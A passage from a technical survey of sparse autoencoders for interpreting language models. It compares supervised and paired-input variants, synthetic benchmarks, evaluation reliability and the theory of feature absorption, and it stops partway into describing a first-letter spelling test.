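Joshi and colleagues tested SSAEs on final-layer activations from Gemma 2 2B. The table shows the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between concept labels and their best-matching latents. The linear probe had direct access to the labels.

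| Data | SSAE | TopK SAE | Public SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French words | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthful and false answers | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Refusals | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The clearest gain is on two correlated concepts. Each pair changed only one of them, and pairs should help most in that situation. The gains on refusals and truthful answers are small, and the probe does better on both, so pairs don't fully replace labels when labels exist.

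The researchers say that pairs can come from any two prompts in a dataset. This makes pairs easy to collect, but it also makes the method's assumptions harder to satisfy. Two random web pages may differ in hundreds of concepts, and across a large corpus almost every concept will change in some pair. If the network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, the linear independence that the guarantee requires is impossible. The guarantee suits datasets in which only a limited set of concepts varies, such as answers to similar questions. When the number of latents exceeded the number of changing concepts, MCC fell substantially, although steering became more accurate.

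### Latents that don't affect the output

A latent can match a variable perfectly and still have no influence on what the network does. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) tested this with artificial languages, whose grammars supply the true variables. They trained small two-block transformers on matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a fragment of English. More than 99% of the strings the models generated were valid.

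SAEs on the output of the first block found several of the grammars' variables. In the arithmetic language, which puts operators before their arguments, one latent fired exactly when the string needed one more expression to be complete. In the English fragment, the SAEs had latents for each part of speech.

The researchers then fixed single latents at chosen values while the models generated text. When a string needed four more expressions, the model wrote four whether the arithmetic latent was set to its maximum, zero or the negative of its maximum, although the maximum should have made it stop after one. Changing the adjective latent also had almost no effect on the parts of speech in the output.

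Despite these results, the networks may still use the variables. The arithmetic model must track unfinished expressions somehow to produce valid strings. It may store the count in several directions, so changing one is not enough, or the second block may use a different direction from the one the SAE learned. Either way, the latent's correlation with the variable did not indicate the latent's effect.

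Menon and colleagues' remedy is a loss on the network's output. For each token, they find the token in the same text with the most similar code. They mix the two codes f₁ and f₂ in a random proportion λ and run the rest of the network, written g, on the result. The loss is the mean squared difference between

g(λf₁ + (1 − λ)f₂) and λg(f₁) + (1 − λ)g(f₂)

If the first code gives a noun a next-word score of 4 and the second gives it a score of 0, an equal mixture should give it a score of 2. The researchers took the idea from work on neighbouring video frames. Their loss depends on whether tokens come from the same text, but not on the order of the tokens.

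With this loss, the SAE for the English fragment learned latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that changed the output as predicted. For example, only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar, and turning up the adjective latent produced more nouns. Stronger interventions quickly made the sentences ungrammatical.

The SAE no longer had latents for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions, and none of the interpretable latents for brackets or arithmetic appeared. Menon and colleagues attribute this to the form of the loss, which is zero whenever g is linear. The word after an adjective depends only on the adjective's part of speech, but the word after a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object. The network has to use attention to determine this, and attention is highly nonlinear.

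The loss doesn't directly reward influence on the output either. A latent with no effect adds nothing to the loss, because g stays constant along that latent's direction. The term favours simple effects over complicated ones, and a network's more interesting computations may well be complicated.

### Feature or probe

The alignment loss in AlignSAE is a classifier's loss, so each slot is partly a probe built into the dictionary. The labels may therefore create a detector for a concept instead of recovering a feature that the network uses. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one match between slots and concepts comes from their training objective and may not reflect how the model organises the information.

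High accuracy doesn't answer the objection, because probes can accurately extract a property that the network doesn't need for its task, as *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found in controlled tests. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) shows how much a probe can learn by itself. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech, but it also reached 71.2% on a control task in which each word had an arbitrary label. Accuracy can be similar for real and arbitrary labels even when the arbitrary ones are much harder to learn. In an example from *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), probes scored 97.5% on real labels and 91.9% on arbitrary ones, but by one measure they needed 85 kilobits of information to learn the real labels and 470 to learn the arbitrary ones.

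A similar control for AlignSAE would divide the 1,000 people into six random groups and train a slot for each group. GPT-2 has to represent who the question is about, so the slots might well learn the groups, even though the groups don't help it answer. The real slots would then need to learn faster or generalise better than the random-group slots to count as evidence of a feature.

In AlignSAE's two-hop experiment, the slots' accuracy rose early in GPT-2's training, while the model's accuracy on new questions stayed low for much longer. Yang and colleagues interpret this as the model organising its knowledge before it learns to use it. The result also shows that a slot can be perfectly accurate even if the network can't use the concept correctly.

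Successful swaps are much stronger evidence than accuracy, since an arbitrary direction would be very unlikely to produce a particular person's university. They show that changing the slot's direction changes GPT-2's output as intended, but the direction may still combine several features. Suppose GPT-2 has one feature for education, which is active for both "university" and "major", and another that separates institutions from subjects. The university slot could learn the sum of "education" and "institution", and swaps would still work perfectly. The direction would then reflect how the labels divide concepts, rather than GPT-2's own features.

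A slot has one advantage over an ordinary probe because it has a decoder. Suppose a feature has the direction (1, 0) and an unrelated feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A probe that ignores the unrelated feature needs weights proportional to (0.8, −0.6). These weights read the first feature correctly, but adding them to an activation also moves it in a direction unrelated to that feature. A slot can use (0.8, −0.6) in its encoder to read the feature and (1, 0) in its decoder to change it. The two-hop task results are consistent with this explanation, since AlignSAE achieved more swaps than a linear probe that identified the relations almost perfectly.

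### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether SAEs should target known concepts. They argue that SAEs have their main advantage when researchers want to find a concept rather than specify one. Their examples of tasks with a specified concept include 113 classification tasks on which classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations. This is unsurprising, because SAE latents are computed from the activations and can't contain more information than they do. Prompting and fine-tuning also outperformed SAEs for steering.

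These competitors are less useful for discovery, since nobody can train a classifier for a concept they haven't thought of. Peng and colleagues point to studies that used SAEs to find which concepts in news headlines predict engagement, and which concepts a language model represents while it writes a rhyme. In the second case, a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that ended with that word. Errors also matter less in discovery, because researchers can check the results without the SAE. If a latent leads them to suspect that headlines about surprise attract readers, they can label the headlines for surprise and test the idea directly.

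On this view, reserving slots is effort spent on tasks for which simpler tools already exist. Peng and colleagues don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts, and note that results on such concepts have been improving. AlignSAE's advantage over a probe in the two-hop task is one such result, but a success rate below 8% is too low for reliable control.

AlignSAE and Concept-SAE both keep free latents, partly so that researchers can still discover unlabelled concepts. Ding and colleagues show four free latents with recognisable content, which they found by manual search. These examples show that discovery is still possible, but not that it works as well as in an ordinary SAE. A better test would train an ordinary SAE of the same size on the same activations and check how many of its unlabelled concepts also appear in the free latents. AlignSAE's decorrelation term might lower that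 number, because it penalises free latents for representing concepts related to the labelled ones, and those may be the concepts that someone studying a labelled topic hopes to discover.

Researchers can avoid this risk by adding the labels after the dictionary is complete. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, first train an ordinary SAE on an image-generating diffusion model and freeze its encoder. For each named concept, they then use 1,000 images and a text description to learn a linear map from the latents to a change in the activation. They keep the latents with the largest weights and leave the others unchanged. However, labels added this late can't improve a bad dictionary. If no small group of latents captures smiling, the map can only combine latents that also affect other things. *CASL* measures such side effects by dividing the change in the target attribute by the average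 change in the others. For smiling, the ratio was 4.5, compared with 3.4 for the best of five editing methods, but both had standard deviations above 2.

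## Testing whether the true features were recovered

Token order, labels and paired inputs all change what an SAE learns. Researchers can't directly check whether these signals bring its latents closer to the network's features, because nobody has a list of the features in a language model. Most studies therefore rely on indirect evidence, mainly good reconstruction and latents that are easy to describe.

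### What reconstruction and descriptions leave open

Latents can pass both tests and still be the wrong ones, like "red circle" in the earlier toy model. An average interpretability score can also hide bad latents among the ones that matter most. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measure a latent's dominance, its share of the sum of all latent values on a token. Across the SAEs they evaluated, the ten latents that fired most often made up a median of 7.8% of that sum. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents, those ten would contribute only 0.06% of an unweighted average. The most dominant latents were also less interpretable than the rest and more often had near-duplicates.

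With synthetic data, researchers can compare an SAE's latents directly with the true features. They choose the feature directions and strengths themselves, sum the directions weighted by strength to get activations, and train the SAE on the activations alone.

### Two measures of recovery

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. It takes the absolute cosine between every decoder direction w and every true direction d, finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total, and averages over the matched pairs:

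MCC = (1/n) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|, summed over the matched pairs

Here n is the number of latents or the number of features, whichever is smaller. For example, suppose there are three perpendicular features and an SAE has learned three latents. The table shows the cosine between each latent and each feature.

| Decoder direction | "dog" (1, 0, 0) | "labrador" (0, 1, 0) | "code" (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
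| (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0 | 0.28 |
| (0.80, 0.60, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The best matching follows the diagonal, so MCC is (0.96 + 0.60 + 1)/3 = 0.85. If each latent could take its nearest feature, the average would be 0.92, and the score would not reflect that the first two latents are both closest to "dog". Some studies, including those on the temporal-instantaneous model and the sparse shift autoencoder, apply the same matching to correlations between strengths instead of cosines between directions.

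A dictionary can have a high MCC and still be incomplete. An SAE with 4,096 latents could score 1 on data with 16,384 features while missing three quarters of them. Random directions score above 0, because in a crowded space every direction is fairly close to some feature.

MCC also ignores when latents fire. For that, researchers treat each latent as a detector for its matched feature. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 combines them:

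F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the feature "dog" is present on 100 tokens, but its latent doesn't fire on the 30 that mention a labrador. If it fires on the other 70 and nowhere else, precision is 1, recall is 0.7 and F1 is 0.82. The latent's direction could still be exactly right, in which case MCC would not detect this failure.

### A large synthetic benchmark

Earlier synthetic tests often used only a few independent features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is much larger, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active per sample. Each feature fires on between about 0.05% and 40% of samples.

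To generate a sample, the program draws a random number for each feature from a correlated Gaussian distribution. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold, which is higher for rare features. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which a child can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child of each parent can fire at a time. The program removes activations that break these rules, assigns a strength to each remaining feature, and adds up their directions.

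The directions are nearly perpendicular. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is the overlap a billion features would have in Gemma 2 2B.

They trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents each. They deliberately used fewer latents than there are features, because this is probably also true of SAEs for language models. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite reconstructing poorly. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, while supervised probes trained directly on the activations reached 0.97. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision.

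Stronger correlation between features improved reconstruction for most of the SAEs but slightly lowered F1. This fits earlier work in which SAEs merged correlated features into one latent. Merging can reduce reconstruction error while making the latent a worse detector of each feature.

Matching Pursuit SAEs showed the clearest conflict between reconstruction and recovery, with the best reconstruction of the five but poor MCC and F1. They select active latents one at a time, each time choosing the latent that best fits what remains of the activation and subtracting its contribution. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better but recovered the features less well.

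A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the remainder and the 4,096 latents all point in random directions. The best-fitting latent then removes about 2% of the squared error in 768 dimensions and about 5% in 256, although it is unrelated to the features present. A more flexible encoder is better at exploiting such accidental overlaps.

SynthSAEBench can't test whether token order helps, because it draws each sample independently, which gives every feature an autocorrelation of zero. A T-SAE trained on these data might still score well because of its Matryoshka blocks, but researchers could not attribute the score to the temporal signal.

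### Random directions as a baseline

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder synthetic test, with 3,200 independent features in only 100 dimensions and an average of 20 features active at a time. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent, whereas a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

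With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

These results probably apply more to extreme crowding than to SAEs in general. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its closest neighbour, more than twice the value in SynthSAEBench. Still, the results show that an SAE can explain most of the variance without finding the true features.

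Korznikov and colleagues then used Gemma 2 2B, where the true features are unknown, to test how well an SAE scores if part of it can't learn. One baseline freezes the decoder at random directions, and another freezes the encoder. A third, the soft-frozen decoder, lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, of which an average of 160 are active.

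| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test swaps latent values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks whether the model changes the country but keeps the language. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

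Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these metrics can't be used to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. That seems right, but the baselines are further behind the trained SAE than they appear from the raw scores. Guessing already scores 0.50 on probing. The editing score averages success at changing one attribute with success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing would also score about 0.50. Measured from that level, the frozen decoder's gain on editing is less than a quarter of the trained SAE's. In a later layer of Gemma, every version, including the trained one, scored 0.49 to 0.51, so the test could hardly have distinguished them. Across layers, models and architectures, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

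The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to the starting direction, whereas the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09 without learning. The baseline can therefore learn a lot about the features without matching any of them exactly. Its strong results show that the metrics don't require accurate directions, but they don't show that ordinary SAEs fail to find them. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their findings as a critique of evaluation rather than a verdict on SAEs.

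### Which benchmarks track true quality

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite for SAEs. He ran each test five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B to measure the test's noise. He also tracked the scores of other SAEs through training and, where possible, compared scores with how well SAEs recovered the true features on SynthSAEBench. The table gives the rank correlation between benchmark score and MCC across the 35 SAEs in that comparison. A dash means he could not or did not make the comparison.

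| Test | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.004 | – |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Causal editing | 0.004 | – |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.016 | – |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | – | −0.03 |

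Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe that is biased on purpose, such as one trained on data where all the doctors are men. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents that matter most for one category and checks whether the probes for other categories still work. Both tests failed badly. With 500 latents removed, their scores fell as the SAEs trained. Even with 10 removed, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin advises against using either test.

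Probing accuracy tracked recovery of the true directions reasonably well, but it can reach its ceiling while recovery is still incomplete. With 16 latents, almost every SAE identified single features with more than 99% accuracy, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Noise in the smaller probing test also affects the comparison with frozen baselines. The frozen decoder and the trained SAE differed by 0.03, which is less than the 0.035 that Chanin considers reliable for a single comparison, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs.

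Distinguishing similar SAEs was harder still. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded chance. Four of those measured reconstruction, two were versions of the larger probing test, and one tested causal editing. On several of the other metrics, a different variant scored best for each seed. T-SAE differs from its Matryoshka baseline mainly in one loss term, so the two may be just as hard to tell apart. Chanin's audit didn't cover the tests in which T-SAE improved on probes for meaning and context.

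### Better recovery without an extra signal

Recovery can improve without new information. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeFOND, which receives the same shuffled activations as an ordinary SAE but uses them better. It has no trained encoder. For each activation, it refines each latent's probability of being on over several steps.

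The refinement subtracts from each latent's evidence whatever the other latents already account for. Suppose only one feature is present, with direction (1, 0) and strength 2. A second latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) overlaps the activation by 1.2, but the first latent already accounts for all of that overlap (0.6 × 2 = 1.2), so no evidence remains for the second. An ordinary encoder can adjust its weights to reduce such interference, but it uses the same weights for every token, and the right correction depends on which other features are present. Vafaii and colleagues prove that when directions overlap, an encoder that gives each latent a single weighted sum of the activation generally can't compute the exact probability that a feature is present.

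BeFOND also rescales the decoder's updates so that, under idealized conditions, the decoder learns common and rare features at the same rate. In plain gradient descent, a feature that fires rarely contributes little to the average gradient, so the decoder learns its direction slowly. In SynthSAEBench, the most common feature fires 800 times as often as the rarest. Adam, the optimizer that most SAEs use, compensates for only part of this difference.

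Vafaii and colleagues tested these ideas on SynthSAEBench with 16,384 latents, one for each feature. The tuned versions in the table use better sparsity and learning rate settings, along with stronger measures against dead latents. Scores for the tuned versions come from a single run, while the others are averages of three.

| Method | MCC | F1 | F1, rarest quarter of features |
|---|---|---|---|
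| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| BatchTopK, tuned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| JumpReLU, tuned | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Matryoshka, tuned | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

BeFOND scores best, but tuning an ordinary SAE improves scores more than switching from a tuned SAE to BeFOND. Tuning raises JumpReLU's MCC by 0.38, and BeFOND adds only another 0.04. If a temporal method beat an untuned baseline by 0.2, that would therefore be weak evidence that the temporal signal helps.

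The results for Matching Pursuit also qualify the earlier finding that its flexible encoder harms recovery. At full width, it does much better than the untuned SAEs. With 4,096 latents, it trails BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka in 768 dimensions, but in 256 dimensions it scores 0.68, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for those three. Flexible inference can resolve real overlaps as well as exploit accidental ones, and which effect is stronger depends on the set-up.

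Most of these comparisons can't separate the effects of BeFOND's inference from those of its learning rule. The clearest evidence that the inference helps comes from an experiment with 4,096 latents in 256 dimensions. MCC was 0.69 when overlapping latents suppressed each other, and 0.28 when the researchers turned off all interaction between latents.

The data probably suit BeFOND particularly well, because its latents are either on or off and most features in the benchmark have similar strengths whenever they fire. The standard version of SynthSAEBench scales a child feature's strength with its parent's, but Vafaii and colleagues turned this scaling off. Data with more varied strengths would be a harder test.

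BeFOND also did well on Gemma 2 2B, where it scored 0.789 on the larger probing test with one latent, compared with 0.774 for a Matryoshka SAE. It scored 0.827 on causal editing, compared with 0.748 for the best ordinary SAE with the same training budget. Both gains exceed Chanin's thresholds for a reliable difference. BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

### Agreement between training runs

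When the true features are unknown, researchers can at least check whether two training runs find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose, cited by Chanin, found that runs differing only in random seed shared about 30% of their features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, measure this agreement by the MCC between two learned dictionaries instead of between a dictionary and the true features.

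Their TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M reached an agreement of about 0.80 with settings chosen to maximise it. Agreement was higher for common latents, with an average cosine of 0.96 for the most frequent matched pairs and 0.51 for the rarest. Pairs with higher cosines also had more similar descriptions. When a language model rated the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10, the average rose from 1.7 for pairs with the lowest cosines to 8.3 for those with the highest.

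If the dictionary has as many latents as there are true features, two runs that recover every feature exactly must learn matching dictionaries. If the dictionary is larger, runs can disagree even though each has found the features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data with 80 features. MCC with the true features was 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. The first score counts only one latent per feature and ignores the other 80, while the second counts all 160.

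High agreement between runs does not prove that the true features were recovered, because every run can learn the same composed features. For example, principal component analysis has no random starting point, so two runs on the same data agree perfectly. In the earlier example with two overlapping feature directions, it finds the same two wrong directions every time, giving an MCC of 0.67.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues found that agreement between runs rose and fell with recovery of the true features in their synthetic experiments, and they propose measuring agreement when the true features are unknown. Agreement tracked recovery when the data combined features at random, but it could fail to do so when the data had parent and child features. Extra signals make the problem worse because they can increase agreement by guiding every run in the same way. Two runs of AlignSAE, for example, should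 have similar slots for "university" because they use the same labels, whether or not GPT-2 has a separate feature for universities.

### What a decisive test would need

A convincing test of a temporal signal needs known features that last for different lengths of time. SynthSAEBench would need only a small change to provide them. Instead of drawing a new random number g for each feature on every token, the program could carry part of the old one forward:

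g(t) = φ g(t−1) + √(1 − φ²) ε(t)

ε(t) is new Gaussian noise with variance one, and φ sets how long the feature lasts. The variance of g stays at one, so the same threshold gives the same overall firing rate. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens would fire again on the next token about 85% of the time with φ = 0.99, and about 13% with φ = 0.5. The correlations and family rules also affect how long features last, so they would need some care.

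The features' timescales should vary as independently of their other properties as possible. If all slow features were also common parents, a Matryoshka SAE could find them without temporal information. The data should therefore include fast parents and slow children, although a child can never outlast its parent. It would also help to make the timescales gradually more similar, because a method that identifies features by their timescales should lose its advantage when all features have the same autocorrelations. Any remaining gain would have to come from something else, such as averaging out noise.

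The most important control scrambles the signal and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. For T-SAE, researchers could replace each token's neighbour with a token from another text. For TFA and the Persistent SAE, they could shuffle the tokens before training. If recovery stayed the same, the benefit would come from the architecture or the extra loss, not from token order. Training on misleading pairs might make the scrambled version worse than using no signal at all, so the unscrambled method should also beat the same SAE without its temporal component.

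Equal budgets mean the same number of latents, the same number of values read by the decoder per token, the same training data and the same tuning effort. The improvement from tuning in the BeFOND experiments shows how much tuning effort matters. Such a test would be straightforward to repeat because synthetic results vary little. In the full-width experiments, MCC differed by less than 0.02 between runs of the same method.

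No published temporal method has met all of these conditions. The test of Song, Sun and colleagues' temporal-instantaneous model against known features comes closest, but its synthetic sequences had only two time steps and no superposition. Bhalla and colleagues gave T-SAE and its Matryoshka baseline the same dictionary size and sparsity. They also varied the distance between paired tokens, but always took both tokens from the same text, so they never scrambled the signal. Their experiments used language models, where the true features are unknown.

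Luo and colleagues paid the most attention to budgets and checked how well the Persistent SAE reconstructs activations from only its 20 largest values. They also used scrambled texts to test a correction added to ordinary SAEs, but did not retrain the Persistent SAE on them. Lubana and colleagues tested TFA on stories with labelled events and on an invented map, so they knew some of the structure but not the feature directions. TFA's dense predicted code also made the budgets unequal. The test of ReSAE, the method for diffusion models, used an equally sparse baseline and prompts that changed at known times, but the feature directions were again unknown.

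## How feature absorption arises and how it is measured

In a public SAE for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81 on that task. However, it does not activate on "short", a word that the language model can spell. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) attributed this failure to latent 1085, which activates on variants of "short", and named the phenomenon feature absorption.

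Latent 1085 represents the word "short", but it also carries part of the direction for "starts with S", which Chanin and colleagues estimated with a linear probe. The probe direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with latent 1085's decoder direction, about a fifth of its similarity with latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so the two latents add roughly the same amount of the S direction.

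To check whether the model uses this component, the researchers ablated one latent at a time, setting it to zero, and measured how far the model's score for the letter S fell relative to other letters. Ablating latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. After they removed the S direction from latent 1085, ablating the rest of it had no significant effect.

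Feature splitting resembles absorption but causes less trouble. In another SAE for the same model, one latent fires on words that start with a lowercase "l" and another on words that start with a capital "L". A classifier that uses both has an F1 about 0.08 higher than one that uses a single latent, and each further latent adds less than 0.01. A person can state the rule for each latent, and together the two cover the letter. Latent 6510, by contrast, fires on words that start with S except "short" and some others, and a reader can't identify those exceptions from the texts where it fires.

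Dorrell treats absorption as a special case of splitting. Both replace a hierarchy with categories that never occur together, such as "lowercase l" and "capital L" in splitting, or "short" and "all other S words" in absorption. In absorption, one category is whatever the more specific latents don't cover.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose a parent feature and its child have perpendicular directions of length one, f₁ and f₂, and strength 1 whenever they are present. The parent is present on 50% of tokens and the child on 10%, always together with the parent. Two latents can represent them in either of these ways, with all biases at zero:

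| Solution | Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Parent | f₁ | f₁ |
| Separate | Child | f₂ | f₂ |
| Absorbed | Parent | f₁ − f₂ | f₁ |
| Absorbed | Child | √2 f₂ | (f₁ + f₂)/√2 |

When the parent occurs alone, both solutions activate only the parent latent, at 1. When the child is also present, the activation is f₁ + f₂. In the absorbed solution, the parent latent is then 1 − 1 = 0 and the child latent is √2, which the decoder turns back into f₁ + f₂. Both solutions reconstruct every token perfectly, but they differ in sparsity. The classic penalty uses L1, which here is the sum of the latent values.

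| Solution | Parent alone (40% of tokens) | Parent and child (10%) | Expected L0 | Expected L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 latent, sum 1 | 2 latents, sum 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Absorbed | 1 latent, sum 1 | 1 latent, sum 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Chanin and colleagues prove a more general result for any degree of absorption δ between 0 and 1. They use the encoder weights f₁ − δf₂ and f₂, and the decoder directions f₁ and f₂ + δf₁. When both features are present, the latents have the values 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

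(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The error is therefore zero for every δ. If p is the share of tokens with both features and q the share with the parent alone, the expected L1 is

q + p(2 − δ)

This falls at the rate p as δ rises, so the penalty favours full absorption whenever the child occurs at all.

Part of the decrease in expected L1 in this proof occurs because the child's decoder direction gets longer as δ grows, which allows smaller latent values. If the direction must have length one, as in many SAEs, the expected L1 becomes q + p(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)). This still falls as δ grows, from 0.60 at δ = 0 to 0.56 at δ = 0.5 and 0.54 at δ = 1 in the example above.

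L0 changes only when δ reaches 1, because both latents remain active until then. TopK and BatchTopK, which limit L0 directly, can favour absorption through the reconstruction error instead. If the limit allows only the child latent to be active on a token with both features, the squared error is (1 − δ)². Training reduces this error by moving more of the parent's direction into the child latent.

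The absorbed solution therefore scores better on the training objective, so more data or longer training won't remove it. The proof compares only one family of solutions, but Dorrell's condition on optimal dictionaries, described earlier, rules out the separate latents more generally for the classic penalty. Dorrell also shows that leaving the child without a latent distorts the parent's direction. With only one latent and a negligible penalty, the best direction in the example is about 13 degrees from f₁, towards f₂.

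Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest that absorption can also arise because training gets stuck. They show that if an SAE can have one latent for all breeds of dog, it can also give one breed its own latent and use another for the remaining breeds. Training can get stuck at some of these solutions because changing only the encoder or only the decoder brings no improvement.

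This analysis leaves out the sparsity advantage of absorption shown in the tables above, because its loss has no sparsity penalty and it treats "dog" only as a set of breeds, without a direction of its own. Training may well get stuck in traps too, and if that were the whole cause of absorption, better optimisation could cure it. But escaping a trap would not lead to separate latents if those gave a higher loss.

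### Toy models

Chanin and colleagues tested the derivation on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, using an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. The SAE trained on 100 million activations, so a shortage of data can't explain the result.

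With less regular data, absorption is often partial. In one experiment, the parent's strength varied slightly around 1:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child latent has a fixed direction, so it always adds about 0.78 of the parent's direction when the child has strength 1. The parent latent adds only what remains of the parent's strength, so it doesn't fire when that strength is below 0.78. As a result, the parent latent fires weakly on some tokens with the child and not at all on others.

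Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy isn't strict. When 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent latent's activation dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 on tokens with both features. In a similar toy experiment, quadrupling the sparsity penalty reduced it to zero on those tokens. This matters for language because most relations between concepts have exceptions.

A BatchTopK SAE also showed clear absorption in a test with 12 features and an average of two active latents per token. An average of 2.14 features were active per token, slightly more than the SAE could represent with one latent each. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit. The experiment therefore demonstrates absorption only when the SAE has too few active latents to represent every feature separately. Real SAEs are probably closer to this case, since their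 reconstructions are far from perfect.

The absorbed solution depends on the encoder and decoder having different weights. If both had to use the absorbed decoder directions, a token with both features would give the parent latent the value 1 and the child latent 1.41, and the reconstruction would contain the parent feature twice. Toy SAEs with tied weights, where the encoder and decoder share the same directions, recovered the true features even with ten features in nine dimensions, although in that case their reconstructions were no longer perfect. Ordinary SAEs can also tilt their encoder weights to reduce interference, which tied weights prevent.

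Some researchers use the word "absorption" for a different failure. In Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, it means that the children's latents disappear and only a shared parent latent remains. Their model has k children active at once, each contributing the parent's direction plus a perpendicular direction of length α. If every active latent costs λ, separate child latents cost λk. A single parent latent costs λ but leaves a squared error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

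λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.50 for two active children and 0.33 for four. With only one active child, the child latent always gives a lower loss. A token that names a single dog breed would therefore give no incentive for this kind of collapse, but it is a typical case for absorption as Chanin and colleagues define it.

### The first-letter test

Spelling is a convenient subject for measuring absorption because the correct labels are known for every word. Chanin and colleagues gave the language model a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word to complete. They recorded the activation at that word and proceeded as follows:

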